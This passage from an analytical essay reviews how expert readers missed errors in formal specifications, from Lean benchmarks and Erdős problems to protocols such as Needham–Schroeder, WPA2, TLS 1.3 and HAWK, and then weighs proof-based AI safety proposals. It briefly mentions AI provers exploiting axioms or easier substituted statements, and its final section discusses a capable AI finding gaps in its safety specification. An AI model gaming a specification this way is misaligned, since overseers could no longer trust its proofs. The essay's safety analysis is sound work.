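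Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, built a tool that warns about such hazards. In collections that AI developers use as benchmarks, it flagged 796 subtractions of natural numbers and 1,518 possible divisions by zero, which Lean also evaluates to 0. Many of the flagged expressions will be harmless, because a condition the tool did not recognise may rule out the dangerous case.

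### Erdős problem 124

Comparing a formal statement with its original does not help if the original is wrong. Erdős problem 124 concerns sums of powers of several different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these three, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of their powers, using each power of each number at most once.

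The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, 3, 4 and 7 each supply a 1, and the available powers in ascending order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A new power x leaves no gap in the numbers one can make as long as x is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier powers. For each d, the powers below x add up to at least

(x − 1) / (d − 1)

Adding this up over every d gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. There is never a gap, so every number can be written this way.

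Without the 1s, the guaranteed total for 3, 4 and 7 drops by three, to x − 4, and the argument fails. It is impossible to make 5 or 6, for example, from 3, 4, 7 and larger powers. The hard question is whether such gaps eventually stop. Erdős and three co-authors asked it in 1996, adding the condition that the chosen numbers have no common factor. In two 1997 problem collections, Erdős left out the restriction on small powers.

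In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 from Formal Conjectures to Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, which solved it within hours. On 30 November Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of the result, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a Lean forum. Within 41 minutes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first check the formal statement. About three hours into the discussion, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, explained that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions of the problem.

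The easier version had been in print for 28 years. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it since, and said he had just put the problem on the website and moved on. Apparently few people had looked closely, as with the libcrux rounding formula. After a surprising proof appeared, experts identified what it proved within hours.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call problem 124 a misformalisation, but Bloom considered the Lean theorem a correct version of a question Erdős had asked. If Erdős meant to ask the harder question, the important mistake was in the 1997 text. The Lean statement contained a separate error, an unintended extra condition. According to Firsching and colleagues, Aristotle's proof did not need that condition.

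### What expert reviewers missed

Three projects had experts review formal statements and also checked the same statements in other ways. Most of this work happened before publication, so the results show what expert reading can miss, but not what the public would have found.

Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 formal statements of recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each statement in depth, looking for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. The team then ran three audits with AI models, which found formalisation mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

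For seven other statements, the models found that the published theorem was false without an additional assumption. Most of these assumptions were trivial. One theorem, for instance, has an inequality containing the logarithm of a size. If that size is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails. Readers of the journal probably passed over such cases because they knew what the authors meant.

The 11 mistakes do not show that AI models find errors better than people do, because the models worked on statements from which reviewers had already removed the errors they noticed. Browning and colleagues do not say how many errors the reviewers removed. The models' instructions also encouraged them to test special cases and look for simple proofs or disproofs. Between the release in August 2026 and the writing of the paper, people submitted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, but nobody found another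 misformalisation. A proof shows that a formal statement is true, but the statement could still be weaker than intended.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, give a fuller breakdown for software. They prepared specifications for 1,006 programming problems, most of them drafted by an AI agent, and corrected 132:

| How they found the error | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| First expert review | 45 |
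| Tests with wrong outputs | 60 |
| Manual review of conditions on results that the tests could not handle | 13 |
| Review of conditions on inputs by two experts | 14 |

The tests checked whether a specification rejected outputs known to be wrong. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 because it did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative.

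The first expert review had missed all 60 errors that the tests exposed, but reviewers spent only about seven minutes on each problem, including its code and proof. When they later focused on the 152 result conditions that the tests could not handle, they found errors in 8.6% of them. The tests found errors in 7.0% of the other 854. The second, narrower review therefore found errors at about the same rate as testing, although the 152 conditions tended to come from harder problems.

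Two experts judged each condition separately, and they also disagreed at first about most of the faulty ones. In ten of the 13 faulty result conditions and 13 of the 14 faulty input conditions, one of the two initially saw nothing wrong. A single expert's approval was evidently weak evidence that a condition was correct, even in short specifications of familiar problems.

These numbers also allow a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many errors neither expert found. Both experts apparently objected to three of the faulty result conditions, and only one objected to each of the other ten. If each expert alone found five of those ten, about 5 × 5 / 3, or eight, further errors remain. The estimate is uncertain because both experts found only three of the same errors, and it would be too low if they tended to miss the same ones.

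Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, compared reading with proof. They used AI models to write each specification in two forms, one that describes a correct answer and one that a computer can run to check an answer. They then tried to prove in Lean that the two forms always agree. Separately, one of the team compared 300 of the specifications with the original problem descriptions, without help from an AI model. Together, the two methods exposed errors in 14:

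| | Proof attempt exposed the error | Proof attempt did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reader found the error | 3 | 9 |
| Reader missed the error | 2 | 286 with no known error |

In the nine cases that only the reader found, both forms contained the same mistake, so the proof that they agreed had succeeded. seL4's proofs have the same limitation when two layers share an error.

One of the errors the reader missed is almost invisible on the page. It had the form

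```
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

Most people would read this as "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does". Lean groups the symbols differently:

```
∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B
```

If i is n or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the formula still requires B to hold. The specification therefore rejected every possible output. A reader who knows what the author meant tends to see the intended grouping, but a proof attempt has to use the actual one.

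All 14 faulty specifications had already passed automated tests and checks by AI models. People reviewed 300 of the 3,037 problems in Wang and colleagues' full collection. If errors that only a reader would find are as common in the other 2,737, about 80 such errors remain there.

Automated checks can also repeatedly miss the same kind of error. Two experts reviewed 100 specifications that Wang and colleagues' trained models had written and the automated checks had accepted. They found ten errors, each a missing limit on the inputs. The checks had barely examined the input conditions.

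### Errors in published benchmarks

CLEVER, a benchmark published in 2025, has 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specifications from the English descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the published ones. When a proof failed, the agent had to explain which specification was wrong. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 published specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

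Earlier researchers had tested the same specifications with generated examples and flagged 18 as defective. Many people may have used CLEVER without studying its specifications, so the 80 errors do not show how many a careful reader would have missed.

Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 expressed an idea incorrectly in Lean. Twelve of these involved the order in which Lean groups symbols, as in the example above. Another 15 used "and" where they needed "if … then". For example, suppose a routine should return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. The specification "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list whatever the routine returns, so no program can meet it.

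Trying to verify programs exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. One agent reported errors in 44 but completed proofs against 34 others. It was more likely to complete a proof when the error made the specification too weak. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed more of the errors, but in two cases an agent proved its specification equivalent to a published one only because no program could meet either.

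Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checking tool on five widely used Lean benchmarks and found 398 faults that Lean could confirm, such as a theorem with a counterexample or with conditions that nothing can satisfy. The tool cannot check whether a formal statement matches its informal original, so it misses many misformalisations.

The 398 faults do not give an error rate either, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, and counted a fault again in each version that contained it. In half of the 398, one benchmark, ProverBench, declared a statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. An AI system could "prove" such a statement by citing the axiom.

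Copying also causes trouble for public review, because the maintainers of one version of a benchmark may never hear of an error reported in another. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that many papers don't say which version they used. A correction may therefore fail to reach people who rely on the faulty statement.

### The formal statements behind major results of 2026

When an AI developer announces a machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture, readers need to check that the formal theorem really is the conjecture. Firsching and colleagues describe three results from 2026 for which Formal Conjectures already contained the statement:

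- Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions built from polynomials. A formal proof in the collection confirmed it.
- Alpöge also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a certain structure based on complex numbers. Alexeev published a formal proof of the existing statement.
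- OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean theorem copied the collection's statement and changed only technical labels, imports and notation.

Nobody can have adjusted an older statement to suit the new proof, and readers can compare the old and new versions line by line. However, the older statement may itself be wrong. Firsching and colleagues describe their general review process, but don't say who compared these three statements with the mathematical literature or how long that took.

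If no trusted statement exists, a person can write one and leave only the proof to the AI system. According to FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev did this for Erdős problem 367, writing the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", such as substituting a theorem that is easier to prove than the real problem.

### How mathematics differs from software

A mathematical problem usually has a written original, so two people who disagree about a formal statement can consult it. Software often has no such original. IronFleet's developers and its auditors disagreed about whether the library should guarantee exactly-once execution, and there was no earlier text to settle it. Even CLEVER's short programming exercises were sometimes ambiguous, and in 13 cases the agents' specifications differed from the published ones although both were reasonable readings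 of the English.

The informal statements of mathematical problems are sometimes imprecise too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Formalising a problem can improve its informal statement. Attempts to write Erdős problem 978 in Lean showed that the informal statement needed several extra conditions, which have now been added.

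Proof attempts also reveal more in mathematics than in software, because experts have some idea of how hard a mathematical problem should be. A very short proof of a decades-old conjecture can make them suspect the statement. When someone remarked on the proof's shortness in the discussion Nguyễn started about problem 124, James Hanson replied that the statement had probably been written down wrong. A short proof that a program meets its specification rarely raises such suspicion, since many correct programs are easy to verify. Errors that make a specification too weak are therefore likely to last longer in software than in a collection of famous conjectures.

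Finally, theorems about numbers or graphs contain no assumptions about hardware, networks or attackers. These collections therefore provide no evidence about how well readers catch false assumptions about a system's environment, such as those about caches in seL4 or attackers in QBFT.

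## Published protocols and algorithms whose specifications were wrong

Unlike theorems about numbers, published protocols depend on assumptions about networks and attackers. Although the best-known protocols have had many expert readers, several faulty designs went unchallenged for about a decade or longer. The people who found the faults had usually used a new tool or considered a situation that earlier readers had left out. Two recent designs, TLS 1.3 and HAWK, went through organised review while they were still drafts or candidates, and reviewers caught some problems before anyone relied on them.

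### A text formatter that lost the last word

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program with a proof that it was correct. The program rearranges a text into lines. Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, gives its three rules:

- A line may break only where the text has a blank or a new-line character.
- Each line must hold as much as possible.
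- No line may be longer than a fixed maximum.

Leavenworth, who reviewed the paper for *Computing Reviews* in 1970, noticed that the output could begin with an unwanted blank. In 1971 Ralph London corrected an error and proved several properties of the new version, including that it printed words correctly, but he did not prove that it printed all of them. The new version could still lose the last word of the text. It stored each word until it reached the next blank or new line, so if the text ended straight after a word, that word was never printed.

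In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart went further and found seven errors in Naur's program, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog summary of Bertrand Meyer's 1985 article of the same title. For example, the program had no explicit way to stop.

A complete proof against a precise specification would have exposed those faults in the program. The specification had faults of its own. It left undefined how the text ends and whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. It was also too strong. If the maximum line length is ten characters, no program can obey the rules for a text containing the 13-letter word "specification", because the word is too long for a line and the rules forbid splitting it.

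Goodenough and Gerhart therefore wrote a longer specification, which went through several revisions, according to *CSE503*, a set of University of Washington course notes. Meyer thought it was about as careful as an English specification could be, but he still found six of the seven kinds of flaw on his list. For instance, it describes the input as a sequence of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another. A reader of the blog replied that this is not a contradiction, because the text says only that the input "can be viewed" as words. So after 16 years of expert attention to a problem of a few lines, people still disagreed about what counted as an error.

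Meyer's remedy was to write a formal specification first and then derive a short English description from it, because formal notation forces the writer to answer questions that prose can leave open.

### The same gaps in formal conditions

Specifications in formal notation had similar omissions. In an appendix to the 1976 report, Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz collected errors from influential publications on programming methods. Four of these publications specified sorting by requiring only that the output be in order, as the first Dafny example did, and left out the condition that it contain the same elements as the input. Some authors had omitted this condition on purpose because they proved it separately, but readers could not always tell.

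Three works from 1969 to 1974 shared a faulty specification for testing whether a number A is prime. The program should set J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it is not. In simplified form, the specification was

```
if J = 0, then no number from 2 to A - 1 divides A
if J = 1, then I divides A
```

A program that sets J to 2 meets both conditions, because neither applies when J is 2. A program that sets I to A and J to 1 also meets them, but it declares every number non-prime. Gerhart had made a similar mistake in a specification for magic squares, grids of different numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum. The specification omitted the requirement about which numbers to use, so a grid of zeros qualified. A computer science professor once set the same incomplete problem as an exercise, and a student submitted a grid of zeros.

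Gerhart and Yelowitz came across these errors in their normal reading. They judged that everyday programming knowledge was enough to reveal most of the errors, and they blamed reviewers and other readers more than the authors. In their "absurd program test", a reviewer looks for the shortest program that satisfies a specification, without starting from the expected solution. The same approach might have helped the people who judged rules for capture the flag.

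### An attacker with an account

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can read it. Leaving out the steps that fetch the keys, it has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
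2. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

In the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, when Bob receives the third message, it should have come from Alice, and only the two of them should know Bob's number. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham, one of the protocol's inventors, analysed it using a formal logic of what each participant may believe, and it appeared to be sound.

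Six years later Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder could impersonate someone else. The attack needs a dishonest person, here called Mallory, who is also a legitimate user:

1. Alice starts a conversation with Mallory and sends her name and random number.
2. Mallory decrypts this message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks that Alice is calling.
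3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read the reply but forwards it.
4. Alice recognises her own number, assumes that the reply came from Mallory and returns Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory now knows Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Alice and Bob follow the protocol exactly. The attack starts when Alice chooses to contact Mallory, so a reader who pictures the attacker as an outsider will not think of it. The formal logic had a similar limit because it assumed the participants were honest. The protocol's specification relied on a wrong assumption about its environment.

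Lowe described the protocol and an intruder in a formal language and used FDR, a program that searches all the possible behaviours of a small system. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe repaired the protocol, confirmed with FDR that a small system was secure, and proved that larger ones would then be secure too. The repair adds Bob's name to the second message, as shown in LSV (2002), an online catalogue of protocols. Alice then stops when a reply supposedly from Mallory carries Bob's name.

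LORIA's *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* points out that the protocol had been public for 17 years when the attack was found. Its three messages were easy to review and known to every specialist in the field, so neither length nor a lack of readers can explain why people missed the attack.

### A proof that discouraged another look

WPA2 protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the password and to produce a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved this exchange secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), a set of slides for the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, summarises their result as proof that the negotiated key stays secret.

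Vanhoef's attack leaves the key secret. After the third message, the device installs the key and starts numbering its data packets from the beginning. It combines the key with each packet's number to produce a string of bits, S, and encrypts the packet by adding S to it bit by bit (without carrying). If the access point does not receive the device's fourth message, it sends the third again. The device then installs the same key again and restarts the numbering. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

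Two packets with the same number now use the same S. If their contents are P1 and P2, the attacker sees

C1 = P1 ⊕ S and C2 = P2 ⊕ S

where ⊕ is the bitwise addition. Adding the two gives C1 ⊕ C2 = P1 ⊕ P2, because S cancels out. If the attacker can guess one packet, such as a standard greeting, the other follows.

The 2005 theorem was still true, but the proved properties were too weak because none of them required that a device never use a key twice with the same packet number.

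In a later talk, *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef recalled being asked at his doctoral examination in July 2016 whether he was sure that WPA2 was secure. It seemed to be, since nobody had attacked it successfully in many years and there was a proof. His discovery of the flaw began later, when he wondered what would happen if a program called its key-setting function a second time. The proof did not cover this detail of the code, which gave an expert on Wi-Fi security a reason to doubt a protocol he had trusted partly because of the proof.

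### A famous algorithm in a small model

Chord, published in 2001, spreads data over many computers without a central index. The computers form a ring in which each one stores the addresses of those that follow it, and they repair the ring as machines join, leave or fail. The Chord paper became one of the most cited in computer networking. Its selling points included "provable correctness", but according to *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010), a set of course slides, the only proof was informal and dealt with computers joining the ring, with no failures.

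The Chord protocol is supposed to repair any disruption eventually if no further disruption occurs. Zave wrote a short model of it in Alloy, a language with an analyser that checks every possible situation up to a chosen size. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave reports that no published version meets this requirement under the Chord papers' own assumptions about failures. A version that combined the best pieces of several papers failed too. The papers also named properties that were supposed to hold at all times, but none did.

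The informal proof was only partly misleading, because Zave could formally prove that the protocol is correct when no failures occur. Readers who saw the word "provable" may have assumed it applied to the whole protocol.

Chord's published design did not achieve its stated goal, and an attempt at a machine-checked proof that it did would have failed. The goal itself was what people wanted, so this is not strictly a specification error. But programmers who implemented Chord used the design as their specification, and a program proved to follow it exactly would have had the same fault.

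The failures occur only when computers join and leave in an unlucky order. A human reader can follow only a few sequences of joining and leaving, and will probably choose typical ones, while the analyser checks every possible sequence for a small ring.

### TLS 1.3 and its drafts

TLS encrypts most web traffic. Researchers had mainly analysed earlier versions after people were using them. For version 1.3, the TLS working group published successive drafts and encouraged outside researchers to analyse them before it settled the design. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* describes the protocol as developed together with several formal analyses and proofs.

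The organised review of TLS 1.3 caught errors before the standard was final. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of protocols, and added a proposed feature that let a server ask for a client's certificate after the connection had begun. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client by combining this feature with the one for resuming an earlier connection. The working group confirmed the problem and changed the design. Because the attack needed both features, a reader who checked each one separately could easily have missed it.

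The working group published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. About eight months later, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on connections that rely on a pre-shared key, a secret that two parties agreed on in advance. Suppose Alice's and Bob's computers share such a key, and each can both start and accept connections. An attacker intercepts Alice's request to Bob and sends it back to her computer, which accepts it because it was made with the right key. Alice then believes she has reached Bob. If she asked Bob's computer to store a backup, her own machine would confirm the request and she would have no second copy.

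Drucker and Gueron found the attack by noticing a gap in a proof. The key usually comes from an earlier connection, in which one party was the client and the other the server. UMBC's *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* (2021), an announcement of a talk by the doctoral student Prajna Bhandary, explains that the proof did not cover keys agreed outside TLS, which either party may use in either role. It also reports that an automatic protocol analyser can find the attack and that two repairs pass formal verification. Existing tools could therefore handle the case once somebody thought to include it.

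Specialists disagreed about how much the omission mattered. In a mailing-list message, *selfie attack*, Kobeissi (2019) found it unsurprising because the formal work had concentrated on other kinds of attack that could do far more damage. Kobeissi had taken part in one of the formal analyses and so had some reason to defend them. Another participant, quoted by Wong (2019) in *selfie attack*, called the problem "obvious in a sense" but thought protocol designers might overlook it.

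Cryptographers had reported attacks similar to Selfie, in which a party ends up communicating with itself, on other protocols in 2010 and 2014. If an organiser had asked reviewers to try every known attack on related protocols against TLS 1.3, they might have found Selfie before the protocol came out.

### HAWK and a misjudged margin

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the recipient of a message check who sent it. Its designers, who wanted it to resist attacks by quantum computers, published it in 2022 and later entered it in a public competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST organises public review of the candidates by publishing them, setting deadlines for each round and collecting comments. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked the public to attack the schemes and find errors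 in their specifications and security proofs.

On 14 May 2026, HAWK became one of nine candidates to reach the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). However, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026), a discussion of the decision, quotes NIST as saying that a main challenge for HAWK would be gaining a fuller understanding of its relatively novel security assumptions.

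HAWK's security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. The scheme disguises a simple lattice, and an attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice would reduce undoing the disguise to a problem of about half the dimension. They had not shown how to find such a symmetry, so their result did not yet affect HAWK. Pulles had also helped design HAWK, so the people looking for attacks included one of its own designers.

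Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, with project-management advice from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day after confirming that the attack roughly halves the size of the main calculation.

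Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, though the exponent in the estimated number of steps falls by less than half. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates 2^108 steps instead of 2^150 for the smaller of the two proposed versions, and 2^182 instead of 2^288 for the larger. An attack on the smaller version would therefore take about four trillion times fewer steps than people had thought, but it is still impractical. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the margin but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

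HAWK's specification described the scheme its designers wanted, but they misjudged its security margin because they were wrong about how hard one mathematical problem is. Comparing the specification with their intentions could not have revealed this error. A verified cryptographic library could implement HAWK perfectly and still have the same weakness.

Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by human experts had nearly succeeded, and van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later in the week of the announcement, perhaps helped by knowing that an attack existed. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new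 mathematics.

Adding reviewers may help even when they are similar. In Anthropic's account of the search, two copies of the model investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work.

The result was also easy to check. Anthropic's code recovers a working key for a deliberately small version of HAWK in a few hours, and anyone can test whether the key signs messages. The same model's improved attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, requires far too much computation to run. The model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then took almost a month to become confident that it was right. If AI systems report many possible faults in specifications, checking the reports could take more human time than finding the faults did.

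### Who looked, and with what

| Case | Time in public before discovery | Finder | Method | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naur's program | 1 to 6 years | Several researchers | Reading, proofs and test cases | Possible |
| Needham–Schroeder | 17 years | Lowe | Automatic search of a small model | Possible |
| WPA2 | 12 years after the proof | Vanhoef | A question about a function in the code | Possible |
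| Chord | About 9 years | Zave | Automatic search of a small model | Possible |
| TLS 1.3, tenth draft | Found before adoption | Cremers and colleagues | Formal model | Organised |
| TLS 1.3, Selfie | About 8 months after adoption | Drucker and Gueron | Examining what a proof left out | Organised, but missed the attack |
| HAWK | About 4 years, before adoption | Claude, with one researcher | Literature search, mathematics and computation | Organised |

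"Possible" in the last column means that experts could examine the design, but nobody arranged for a range of them to do so before people adopted it. Lowe, Vanhoef and Zave each found a fault that many other specialists had missed. They asked a different question or used a different tool from earlier readers, and probably did not differ in general ability.

Organised review has the better record here, particularly because HAWK and the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 failed before anyone depended on them. Unlike people who happen to read a finished standard, an organiser can set a deadline and delay adoption until the analysis is done. Organised reviewers may still share an assumption, as the researchers who proved TLS 1.3 secure did about pre-shared keys.

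The difference in time is weaker evidence than it looks. Lowe's tool did not exist in 1978, which explains part of the 17-year delay. TLS 1.3 and HAWK also attracted more specialists and money than a typical protocol would, whoever organised the review. TLS 1.3 is only eight years old, so if it has a fault as well hidden as the one in Needham–Schroeder, people may not find it until 2035.

Like Heartbleed and the other famous flaws, these cases are well known because somebody found a fault, so they cannot be used to estimate how often expert readers miss errors. Researchers would instead have to choose a set of new protocols before anyone knew which were faulty and follow all of them for many years.

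## What the evidence means for proof-based AI safety claims

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before anyone runs them. Such a proof would depend on a specification of safety, and the main proposals rely on people to agree on, read or audit it. Safety specifications will probably be harder to review than those of kernels, compilers or protocols, because no standard defines harm, the assumptions cover far more of the world, and a capable AI system may exploit gaps that ordinary software would rarely reach.

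### The proposals and what they ask of people

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI to take the form of program code that carries its own proof. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge and algorithms, writing a specification, generating code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Secure hardware would check the proof before doing anything risky, so a DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof.

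Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep the specification "in the hands of humans" and use advanced AI to help make sure it includes every desirable property. They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts. AI developers would have to meet safety standards "agreed upon by society", and hardware would enforce them automatically. The comparison is imperfect because a regulator's experts, unlike hardware, can object to a danger that no rule mentions.

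Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

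The evidence can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should express society's risk criteria, "ideally" chosen through "collective deliberation". They also rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. At level 3 of 5 for world models, human experts in the relevant field have fully audited the model. At level 5 of 7 for specifications, AI writes the specification but people audit all its parts. For neither level do they specify the number of auditors or how to measure the quality of the audit.

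The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple launched the programme but has since become its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting teams to build specialised AI because general models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities.

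The programme's aims have also narrowed. It began with the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. Until it ends in late 2027, the programme will focus on tools for modelling and proof, and on applying them first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Verifying such a firewall is much closer to verifying seL4 than to proving that an advanced AI system will do no harm.

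Ammann's thesis also has the most detailed plans for review. As AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to audit these carefully. The programme seeks tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and processes through which different groups can deliberate about acceptable risks. If the tools work, a small human team should be able to audit the output of a much larger group of AI agents.

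This is organised review by a few well-equipped people, which has a better record than posting a specification online for anyone to read. The tools will be open source by default, but some applications may have proprietary or sensitive parts, so outsiders may be unable to read the specifications a safety claim depends on.

### Agreeing on a goal and checking a formula

Ammann's 2025 reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, lists openness among the advantages of these methods. Outsiders can audit the guarantees independently, and the public can have a say in the specification, whereas companies often keep secret the instructions they give their AI systems. Openness makes it possible to find errors, but whether anyone finds them depends on the remaining steps of public review, which here involve two separate tasks.

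Deciding what people want is a different task from checking whether a formula expresses that decision. A citizens' panel could decide, for example, that a medical device may cause at most one death per million treatments, but be poor at checking whether a formula sets that limit. The players in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment knew exactly what counted as winning, yet they misjudged more than half of the rules. A specification can therefore have full democratic approval and still contain an error that none of the people who approved it could see.

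### Why safety is harder to specify than a kernel

**No standard defines harm.** People who reviewed libcrux could compare its rounding formula with the published ML-KEM standard. In most of the known errors in Formal Conjectures, the formal version departed from an accurate original. Philipp tells teams that use AI to write verified software that their remaining duty is to review the specification against the standard. An auditor of a general safety specification has no such document to check it against. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

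Goals that seem precise can be hard to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But Shellshock let strangers run commands on a server without logging in, and in Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the attacker was a legitimate user. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether either case counts as gaining access.

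**The world model is a very large environment assumption.** The assumptions behind seL4 mostly concern processors, and some were wrong for years. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a formal model, about 7,000 lines long, of one Arm processor design's instructions. They conclude that it almost certainly differs from every real chip in some cases that Arm's manual leaves open, although this probably did not matter for the properties its authors proved. For an AI system that diagnoses patients, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model of the human body and environmental causes of disease.

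People could not write a model of that size by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write or learn much of it. They also describe specifications that use neural networks to define human concepts. A reader might then approve the formula "the system never harms a person" without being able to see what the network classifies as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

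(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001 and each step is an hour, this is 93% over three days but only 49% over 30 days. A larger problem is that somebody has to estimate ε, and reviewers cannot say how likely a danger is if they have not thought of it.

**A capable system may find gaps in its specification.** An AI system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal may in effect look for behaviour that its specification should forbid but doesn't, which a kernel does not do. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a specification allows is harmful. A system that picks an allowed plan at random will cause harm once in 10,000 tries on average. If it compares 10,000 random plans, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. If harmful plans also score better on the system's goal, it will choose one whenever one turns up. The same formula gives the chance that a group of readers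 will find an error, but here more searching makes harm more likely.

Dalrymple and colleagues call this problem a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. A requirement missing from the specification has no proof, so their warning applies to it too.

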